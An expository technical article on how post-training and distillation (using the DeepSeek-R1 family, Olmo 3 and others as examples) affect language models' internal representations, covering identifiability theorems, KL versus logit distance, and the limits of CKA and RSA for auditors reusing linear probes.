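# Comparing internal representations across base, RL-tuned and distilled language models

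## Base models, post-training and internal representations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train one in two phases. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to predict the next token well across trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model that continues documents. Post-training covers all later training that shapes the model's behavior, such as training it to answer questions, refuse some of them, or work through a mathematics problem at length before giving a result.

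Post-training starts from existing weights, so a single base model often has several descendants. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which links models that share no weights. Models linked in either way are relatives. Researchers compare relatives to learn how much of a base model's internal workings remains in its descendants, and whether two models that behave alike also work alike internally.

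The DeepSeek-R1 family, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, is a convenient running example because it contains nearly every kind of related model. It begins with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights that was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

### How a base model gets its descendants

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict each response token by token. This is the same objective as in pretraining, applied to far less text. The training signal is dense, with a target token at every position, but it is only as good as the examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) argued that human-written solutions often leave out checking and reconsidering, which a model would need examples of to learn.

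A preference carries less information per response than a written example, but people can use preferences to convey qualities that nobody knows how to write an example of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which one people prefer. The language model then writes new responses, and training shifts it towards those with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Sometimes a model judges the pairs instead of people. For R1's helpfulness reward, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, the company's own chat model, judge each pair four times, and they kept the 66,000 pairs for which the average judgment was clear enough.

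Reasoning RL replaces the preference with a check. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not; a program has to pass test cases. Nobody shows the model how to get there. The most used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of responses to each question (16 in R1's case) and scores each response against the rest of its group. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

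$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, no response beats the others and the correctness reward contributes nothing for that question.

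GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. In R1's training the penalty was small, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from its base but did not limit how far it could drift in total.

Applying this to DeepSeek-V3-Base with no SFT produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. R1 therefore went through four stages: SFT on a few thousand cleaned-up reasoning traces, a round of reasoning RL, more SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a second round of RL that used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. An internal difference between R1 and its base could come from any of these stages, even though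 "an RL model" is fair shorthand for R1. R1-Zero is therefore the cleaner case for isolating the effect of RL.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a still cleaner case. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a base model and three kinds of model trained from it. The Think and Instruct models go through SFT, then DPO, then RL with checkable rewards, while the RL-Zero models go straight from the base to RL. The release includes the data and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can compare the model before and after each stage.

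Some base models have already been trained on chat or reasoning data. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training. Guo and colleagues noticed that the web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek had not added these on purpose. Comparing a model before and after post-training can therefore understate the effect of chat or reasoning data.

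### Two things called distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term refers to two procedures that give the student quite different information.

In logit distillation the student matches the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The sky is", and the teacher gives 60% to "blue", 30% to "clear" and 10% to "grey". Ordinary SFT on a text that continues with "blue" tells the student only that "blue" came next. Logit distillation gives it all three numbers. In the notation of Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, if $q(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi(a)$ the student's, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

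$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

which is zero only when the two distributions agree. In this form the method needs access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share.

In trace distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student goes through ordinary SFT on them. It counts as distillation because the teacher wrote the training text. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) points out that this works across architectures and with teachers whose probabilities are unavailable. According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), most recent distillation of language models takes this form.

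The R1-Distill models are trace-distilled. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six existing models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on 804,745 samples, with no RL stage. About 600,000 of the samples are reasoning traces, mostly mathematics and code, and the rest cover tasks such as writing and factual questions. The reasoning traces came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training, not from the finished model, as the usual description "samples curated with R1" might suggest. R1 itself was then trained on the same samples. If R1 and an R1-Distill model have similar internal representations, the shared training data is one possible explanation.

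| Model | Starting weights | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT, then RL (chat model) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reasoning RL only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT and RL in alternation |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on the 800,000 samples |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on the 800,000 samples |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | SFT on the 800,000 samples |
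| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on the 800,000 samples |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | Reasoning RL only |

DeepSeek's 70B model started from a chat model, so any difference between it and Llama's 70B base model would combine the effects of Meta's post-training and DeepSeek's.

The models in the last two rows have the same starting weights but different training signals. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the distilled model scores 94.3% and the RL model 91.6%. On the harder AIME, they score 72.6% and 47.0% respectively.

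Distillation also provides far more training signal than reasoning RL. The distillation set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, at an average of about 5,355 per sample, and each student went through it two or three times. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million responses, each graded right or wrong. This difference is a rough reason to expect distillation to change a model's internals more than reasoning RL does, but the amount of signal does not determine how far the weights move.

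Researchers can compare a distilled model (the student) with its base, the model it started from, or with its teacher. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, have the same architecture and split text into the same tokens, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's. Subtraction makes no sense between the student and its teacher, because the student has 8 billion weights, the teacher has 671 billion, and they have none in common. That comparison requires methods that don't depend on either model's particular coordinates. Researchers can infer little about one comparison from the other, since a student could imitate its teacher's answers well while its internal representations stay close to its base's.

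Some later models cannot be classed as only RL-tuned or only distilled, because their training combines both methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family for which DeepSeek first trained separate experts for mathematics, coding and other domains, each by SFT and then GRPO, and then merged them by on-policy distillation. In that procedure, the student generates the text and the teachers supply the probabilities it is trained to match. Song and Zheng explain that a student trained only on other models' text gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes.

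### What there is to compare inside a model

While a model processes a prompt, each of its internal units outputs a number, its activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends; activations change with every input. In a transformer, the architecture of all these models, most comparisons use the residual stream: one vector per token, to which each layer adds its output before the next layer takes over. If the vector is (1, 0, 2) and a layer outputs (0, 3, −1), the next layer receives (1, 3, 1). Real vectors are longer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, worked with 3,584 numbers per token for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. (Newer designs complicate this. In *DeepSeek-V4* the residual stream is a small stack of parallel vectors that the model mixes between layers, so tools made for a single running sum would need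 some adapting.)

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares models' activations on true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false ones such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The mean activation over the true statements minus the mean over the false ones gives a truthfulness direction, and a new statement's position along it indicates whether the model represents the statement as true.

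A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier. Given an activation $x$, it computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, with the weights $w$ and offset $b$ fitted to labelled examples. Tsatsos trained probes to separate unsafe requests ("How can I kill a person?") from safe ones with the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). As a toy example, suppose a probe has $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, and a positive score means unsafe. An activation of (2, 1) scores 1.5 and is classified as unsafe, while (0.5, 1) scores −0.75 and is classified as safe. If further training moves the first activation to (4, 4), its score is still 1.5, because the move is perpendicular to $w$. A much smaller move in the direction opposite to $w$ would change the classification. The distance a representation moves therefore does not determine whether a probe still works.

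A researcher using a probe decides in advance what to look for, while a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from unlabelled activations. It then rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few features. With invented numbers, the sum for the Python question might be 3.1 times a feature that is active on programming text plus 1.4 times one that is active on ending or stopping things, with thousands of other features at zero. Researchers work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it. Crosscoders learn a shared dictionary for two models.

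### Similar answers and similar internals

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional similarity from representational similarity. Functional similarity measures how far two models' outputs agree on the same inputs, while representational similarity compares their activations at some layer on those inputs. Two models can be similar in either sense without being similar in the other. One model might get 16 × 25 = 400 by recalling it and another by working out 4 × 100, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the difference. Two models with nearly the same activations can also give opposite answers, if one assigns "yes" a probability of 51% and the other 49%.

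If two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer accounts for the whole difference. Matching outputs, however, don't show that the representations match. Klabunde and colleagues add that they may not even show that the models are functionally similar in general, since two models can agree on easy inputs and differ on unusual ones.

"Similar representations" also has no meaning until someone decides which differences to ignore. For example, a researcher can rotate every activation in a layer by 90 degrees and rotate the next layer's weights to match, and the model will compute exactly what it did before. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for comparing whole geometries, ignores such a rotation. Whether representational similarity analysis (RSA), another common score, ignores it depends on how the researcher measures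 the distance between two inputs, because a rotation preserves Euclidean distances but can change correlations taken across units. A probe fitted before the rotation may fail completely after it. Two models can therefore be identical by CKA even though a tool made for one doesn't work on the other.

Whether post-training preserves internal representations matters most to someone who has audited one model and must now judge its successor. Suppose an auditor has a working probe for harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, and then Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B are released. Starting over would require new labelled prompts, new activations and a new fit for each release. Reusing the old probe avoids this work, but it relies on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, that the successor represents harmfulness closely enough to the way its base did. If the assumption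 is false, the probe still produces scores, and the auditor can't tell from them that anything is wrong. Testing the successor's behaviour helps only in part. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, without the company's external filter, 17.6% of DeepSeek-V3's responses were unsafe, compared with 25.2% of R1's. Two descendants of one base can therefore behave differently, but these results don't show whether a probe for harmful requests would still work on both. A single check of the internal representations is also unlikely to be enough, because some may change more than others. When Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version, the truthfulness direction had barely changed, but the refusal direction had changed a good deal.

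## What matching outputs imply about matching internals

Comparing two models' outputs is much easier than comparing their internals, so an auditor would like to infer matching internals from matching outputs. A theorem justifies this inference for the last layer of a language model, as long as the outputs agree exactly. Related models never agree exactly, and whether near-agreement guarantees anything about their internals depends on how one measures the agreement.

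### Identical outputs

By its last layer, a language model has turned the text so far, $x$, into a vector $f(x)$ of $m$ numbers, the text's embedding. This is the final state of the residual stream. The model also stores a vector $g(y)$ of the same length for every token $y$, the token's unembedding. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

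$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}$$

Only the dot products affect the output, so the vectors themselves have some freedom. Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding, for example, leaves every probability as it was. More generally, one can multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and every unembedding by the inverse of that matrix's transpose. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that models of this form have essentially no other freedom. (The one exception is harmless: adding the same vector to every unembedding raises all of a text's logits equally, which softmax ignores.)

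The proof assumes a diversity condition, which requires the model to use all $m$ dimensions of its space for both texts and tokens. Formally, the vectors $f(x)$ must span $\mathbb{R}^m$, and so must the vectors $\tilde g(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$, where $y_0$ is a fixed reference token. Spanning the space with $\tilde g(y)$ takes at least $m+1$ tokens. Language models have far more than that. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. However, having enough tokens doesn't guarantee diversity.

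Now take two models with the same $m$ and the same tokens, at least one of which satisfies the condition. If $p(y \mid x) = p'(y \mid x)$ for every text and every token, there is a single invertible matrix $A$ such that

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad \tilde g(y) = A^{-\top} \tilde g'(y)$$

Dividing each token's probability by the reference token's and taking logarithms cancels the normalising sum, which leaves $f(x)^\top \tilde g(y) = f'(x)^\top \tilde g'(y)$. For $m$ tokens whose vectors $\tilde g(y)$ are linearly independent, let $L$ be the matrix with those vectors as columns, and let $L'$ be the matrix of the second model's vectors for the same tokens. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and since $L$ is invertible, $f(x) = L^{-\top} L'^\top f'(x)$. The matrix $A = L^{-\top} L'^\top$ is the same for every text. The argument doesn't depend on the earlier layers, so the two models can have quite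 different architectures up to the last layer.

If a linear map $A$ takes a second model's representations to the first model's, a probe with weights $w$ on the first model has an exact equivalent on the second, with weights $A^\top w$. To get it, the auditor has to find $A$ or refit the probe. For example, the toy probe from the previous section, with weights (1.5, −1) and offset −0.5, scored an unsafe request, (2, 1), at 1.5. A second model with the two coordinates swapped throughout gives identical outputs but represents the same request as (1, 2). The original probe scores that at −1, which classifies it as safe. Swapping the probe's weights as well brings the score back to 1.5.

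*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different widths and to models that fail the diversity condition. In such models, part of the embedding may have no effect on the output. If two models have identical outputs, the parts that do have an effect are still related by a linear map, but the rest can differ in any way. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in every model with a given output distribution or in none. One such property is a linear boundary between texts for which the model would answer "yes" to an appended question, such as whether the text is in English, and texts for which it would answer "no".

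The extension covers a student narrower than its teacher, but the two must share a vocabulary. R1 and R1-Distill-Llama-8B split text into different tokens, so the theorem cannot apply to that pair.

### Nearly identical outputs

The obvious way to measure how closely two models agree is the KL divergence between their predictions, averaged over inputs, which logit distillation usually minimises. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the two models' embeddings remain far from linearly related.

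Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, each label has an unembedding of length $\rho$ that points in its own direction. Each input's embedding is closest in angle to its correct label, so the inputs form one cluster per label. In the second model, the labels are shuffled among the directions, and each cluster moves with its label. Neighbouring clusters in one model are now far apart in the other, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As $\rho$ grows, the correct label's lead over the others grows in proportion, and both models put nearly all their probability on it. The KL divergence between them goes to zero, but the embeddings stay as mismatched as before because they don't depend on $\rho$.

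Nielsen and colleagues measured the mismatch by mean canonical correlation (mean CCA). CCA finds a direction in each model's space such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search among the remaining directions until it has $m$ pairs. Mean CCA is the average of the $m$ correlations. It is 1 when an invertible linear map connects the two sets of embeddings exactly, and 0 when they have no linear relation. If two models have identical outputs and satisfy the diversity condition, their mean CCA is 1, but their CKA can be lower because CKA ignores only rotations and uniform rescaling. In a simulation of the construction, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

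Near-zero probabilities make this possible. KL weights each disagreement about a token by the token's probability, so even a huge disagreement about a very unlikely token adds almost nothing to the total. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million, another gives it one in a trillion, and both give the remaining probability to the same alternative token. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a million, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.000013. The proof of the theorem, by contrast, uses log-ratios in which an unlikely token counts as much as a likely one. After "The sky is", most tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary are implausible, and how a model ranks them barely affects KL.

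Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues looked for this effect in practice by training image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean CCA of 0.55. This is the same kind of rearrangement as in the construction, but the two models' outputs were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1.

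### Measuring the difference in logits

If KL overlooks unlikely tokens, one remedy is a distance that counts every token equally. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used the squared difference between the two models' logit vectors $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$, averaged over inputs:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \, \lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2$$

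Each vector has one entry per token, shifted so that its entries average zero, because adding a constant to every logit changes no probability. For two models of the same width $m$, a small logit distance does guarantee similar representations:

$$\text{mean CCA} \ge 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the variance of one model's logits along the direction in which they vary least, excluding directions in which the architecture permits no variation. If a model barely uses one of its dimensions, $\mu_m$ is small and the guarantee is weak.

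For example, the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions. If $\mu_m$ is 1, the formula guarantees a mean CCA of 0.9 only when the squared logit distance is below about 77. Spread over 50,000 tokens, that is a typical error of 0.04 per logit, which is a strict but meaningful requirement.

Similarly, if a linear probe can read a concept from one model's embeddings, some linear probe can read it approximately from the other's. The error is at most a constant times the squared logit distance, and the constant is larger for probes that amplify small differences in logits. As with exact equality, the first model's probe may not work on the second.

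Most developers know the KL divergence and not the logit distance, so the relation between the two matters. Provided that both models give every token a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below 1/3,

$$2\, d_{\text{KL}} \le d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

Even when the KL divergence is small, the right-hand side can be too large to guarantee that the logits are close. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.01 and the smallest token probability, $\tau$, is one in a million. Then $(\log \tau)^2$ is about 191, so $4(\log \tau)^2/\tau$ is about 764 million, and multiplying by 0.01 gives a bound of about 7.6 million on the squared logit distance. But because probabilities sum to 1, the squared logit distance between two models that never go below one in a million is at most about 1.1 million, whatever they predict. Even a KL divergence of one in a million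 would give a bound of 764, ten times too large for the GPT-2 example. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) also showed that the factor $1/\tau$ is unavoidable, apart from logarithmic terms, so a better proof couldn't remove it.

High mean CCA doesn't imply matching outputs either. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) built a five-label example in which the second model's embeddings are the first model's rotated by 45 degrees, and its unembeddings are the first model's rotated by 45 degrees in the opposite direction. Mean CCA is 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings, but the second model assigns label 2 to inputs that the first assigns label 1. They therefore defined a stricter measure of dissimilarity, in which they build the linear map from the two models' unembeddings and test how well that map fits the embeddings. Under a slightly stronger version of the diversity condition, this measure is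 zero only when the outputs are identical.

### Three distillation experiments

The theory suggests that a student trained to match its teacher's logits should end up with representations more similar to the teacher's than a student trained on KL. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested this on three classification tasks. Synth is an artificial task with seven labels, and both its inputs and embeddings are two-dimensional. CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes, and the embeddings had 50 dimensions. SUB has synthetic images of birds from 33 classes, and each image is annotated with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The SUB teacher had ten-dimensional embeddings and learned both the classes and the attributes, but its students were trained only to match its class predictions.

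Each task had five teachers, and each teacher had five students of each type. One type minimised KL divergence, another minimised the squared difference in logits, and a third minimised the absolute difference in logits, which tends to make training more stable.

| Task | Model | Class accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | Teacher | 0.999 | – | – |
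| Synth | KL student | 0.999 | 0.580 | – |
| Synth | Logit student (absolute) | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| Synth | Logit student (squared) | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher | 0.540 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL student | 0.480 | 0.515 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit student (absolute) | 0.492 | 0.767 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit student (squared) | 0.493 | 0.763 | – |
| SUB | Teacher | 0.91 | – | 0.92 |
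| SUB | KL student | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| SUB | Logit student (absolute) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| SUB | Logit student (squared) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

Accuracy on Synth could not distinguish the students, but only the logit students' clusters were arranged like the teacher's. For example, class 1 was next to classes 2 and 6 in one teacher's embeddings. It had the same neighbours in the logit student's embeddings but not in the KL student's.

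The SUB result matters most to an auditor. The KL students classified birds slightly better than their teacher, but linear probes recovered the attribute from their embeddings only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher's embeddings and 3% for guessing. The pattern held when the students had narrower embeddings of two to ten dimensions. KL students soon matched the teacher's class accuracy but did badly on attributes at every width.

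On Synth and SUB, the logit students also ended with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise KL. The KL students could therefore have come closer to their own target, and some of the gap in mean CCA may reflect poor optimisation rather than the freedom KL leaves for representations to differ from the teacher's. CIFAR-100 is the fairer comparison because Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report no such advantage for the logit students there. The gap on CIFAR-100 is smaller but still large.

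A teacher's ordering of very unlikely labels may be partly noise, and a student trained to match the teacher's logits learns that noise along with the structure.

### From classifiers to related language models

These guarantees apply only to the last layer. A hidden layer can change without affecting the output, as in the earlier example of a rotated layer, and the change can be much less orderly than a rotation. Auditors often put probes in the middle of a model, where the theorem does not apply. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends a weaker result, similarity up to an error tolerance, to other layers. This result assumes that the rest of the network neither stretches nor squeezes distances beyond fixed limits, which is hard to check in a real model.

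The distillation experiments also did not include language models, which Nielsen and colleagues (2026) name as an open question. KL remains a standard choice for language models. For example, *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) trains its students on KL at the output layer alone. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) considers squared differences in logits but develops a different loss on logits, arguing that softmax discards much of the information about minor tokens in a teacher's logits. Neither paper shows whether a language model trained on logits would keep more of its teacher's representations.

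Trace distillation has the same weakness, because training on text sampled from a teacher is equivalent, on average, to minimising KL. The weakness is worse in practice, since a token with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear in the sampled text.

The evidence from language models is more encouraging than the worst case. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and compared every pair of models, using a form of CCA that first discards low-variance directions. The last layers were more linearly related than the three earlier layers they checked, as the theorem would suggest. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps with an offset between the final hidden states of independently trained language models. The mapped states still worked for classification and for detecting unusual inputs, and in some cases for generating text. These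 models' outputs weren't identical, so something other than the theorem must explain the similarity. Size may be part of the explanation, since wider networks learned more similar representations in small synthetic experiments by Nielsen and colleagues (2025).

The theorem's premise fails for a base model and its chat or reasoning descendant, because post-training is meant to change the outputs. The size of that change is a poor guide to how the internals changed. Suppose post-training only doubled every embedding. A model that gave "blue", "clear" and "grey" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would now give them 78%, 20% and 2%, a KL divergence of 0.12. Mean CCA would still be 1, and every probe would have an exact translation. By contrast, the shuffled-clock construction had a mean CCA near zero with a KL divergence over a thousand times smaller.

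If post-training leaves the unembeddings unchanged, any change in the model's probabilities must come from a change in its final embeddings.

The theorem also doesn't account for where training started, which probably matters most when comparing related models. In the worst case, two models arrange their clusters independently. But a fine-tuned model starts with its base's arrangement, and little in ordinary post-training obviously rewards replacing it. This is a reason to expect similar internals in a distilled student and its own base, but it usually doesn't apply to the student and its teacher.

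## How CKA and RSA compare two models, and where they mislead

The guarantees in the previous section apply only to the last layer, so researchers must measure how similar two models are in the middle layers. The two most common measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), each compare two layers with a single number. Either number can be close to 1 even when one model has lost a distinction that matters for safety, and CKA can be close to 1 for two sets of random vectors.

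### From activations to a score

RSA comes from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presented it as a way to relate brain recordings to computational models. A neuron has no obvious counterpart among a model's units, so RSA, like CKA, first measures how similar the representations of different inputs are within each system, then compares those similarities across systems.

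To compute CKA, a researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through both models and records one activation vector per input, at a chosen layer and token position. The matrix $X$ holds the first model's vectors, one per row, and $Y$ holds the second model's. The two models can have different widths. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs.
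2. Within each model, take the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives two $n \times n$ tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$.
3. Multiply the tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each table.

In the linear form that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used in most of their experiments, the result is

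$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert_F \, \lVert YY^\top \rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

RSA usually fills the tables with distances instead of dot products, then correlates one model's list of $n(n-1)/2$ distances with the other's. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes this as a choice of two functions, one for comparing inputs and one for comparing tables, so "RSA" covers a family of scores. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists the popular distances as Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance (Euclidean distance after rescaling to even out the noise) and correlation distance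 (1 minus the correlation between two vectors across units). It recommends comparing the tables with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances.

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) showed that linear CKA is identical to RSA on squared Euclidean distances if RSA centres the distance tables and compares them by cosine similarity. Without the centring, RSA can give a positive score to representations that CKA scores at zero.

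*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) introduced CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment), a local variant of CKA. The paper argues that models' representations converge as the models improve, even between image and text models, but CKA had shown only a weak trend towards convergence. The paper attributes this to CKA counting every pair of inputs, including pairs like an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact similarity may not matter. CKNNA keeps the products in step 3 only for pairs $i, j$ where $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both models. As $k$ approaches the number of inputs, CKNNA becomes ordinary CKA. A simpler measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, drops the dot products and reports the average fraction of neighbours that the two models share.

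### Which changes each score ignores

A researcher can also compare two models without the tables, by taking the cosine similarity between their activations for each input and averaging over inputs. This requires the coordinates of one model to correspond to those of the other. *Representational geometry* notes that this correspondence can be hard to establish between two brains, or between a brain and a model. A base model and its fine-tuned descendant have it by default, but a student and a teacher of different widths do not.

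| Change to one model's activations | Linear CKA | RSA (Euclidean) | RSA (correlation distance) | Per-input cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all of them together | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply all of them by 2 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Add one fixed vector to all of them | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Stretch a single coordinate | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

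Rotating the activation (10, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 10), and the cosine between the two is 0. If the same rotation applies to every input's activation, CKA is still exactly 1. The cosine is more relevant to an auditor with an existing probe, because such a rotation can break the probe.

Mean CCA, the score from the previous section, also ignores the stretching of single coordinates, which makes it unsuitable for most hidden layers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property gives the same value for all representations at least as wide as the number of inputs, as long as the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, mean CCA would be 1 for almost any two models. Kornblith and colleagues also tested how often a layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth, using ten image networks that differed only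 in their random starting weights. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time and mean CCA 1.4%. On transformers, however, all the scores they tried did reasonably well, and CKA had no clear lead.

### A safety distinction that hardly affects the score

Suppose four prompts have these activations in a base model:

| Prompt | Topic | Safe? | Base model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
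| A | Programming | Yes | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |
| B | Programming | No | (10, −1) | (10, 0) |
| C | Cooking | Yes | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) |
| D | Cooking | No | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) |

The first coordinate encodes the topic, and the second separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. In the second model, that second coordinate is always zero, so no probe of any kind can distinguish A from B or C from D.

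The columns already average zero. In the base model, A's dot products with A, B, C and D are 101, 99, −99 and −101. In the second model they are 100, 100, −100 and −100. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and summing gives 160,000, and the tables' sizes are $\sqrt{160{,}016} \approx 400.02$ and 400, so

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{160{,}000}{400.02 \times 400} \approx 0.99995$$

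RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation gives 0.99999. The distance tables show that the distance between A and B has fallen from 2 to 0, but the correlation depends almost entirely on the contrast between the short distances and the four of about 20. The per-input cosine is 0.995 for every prompt. CKNNA with $k=1$ is exactly 1, because each prompt's nearest neighbour in both models is the prompt on the same topic with the opposite safety label.

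The cause is that CKA weights each direction by its variance, and the weighting is steep. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component (one of the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance, in order). If component $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ and the noise replaces component $k$, then

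$$\text{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Losing a component with 1% of the variance of the dominant one therefore lowers CKA by about 0.0001. Cloos and colleagues also adjusted random noise to maximise its CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains. In one of the recorded experiments, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, a classifier was less accurate at identifying the monkeys' current task from the optimised noise than from the recordings.

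*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two models agree, averaged over a distribution of possible tasks. An auditor usually cares about one task, and the average can stay high even when the readouts disagree on that task.

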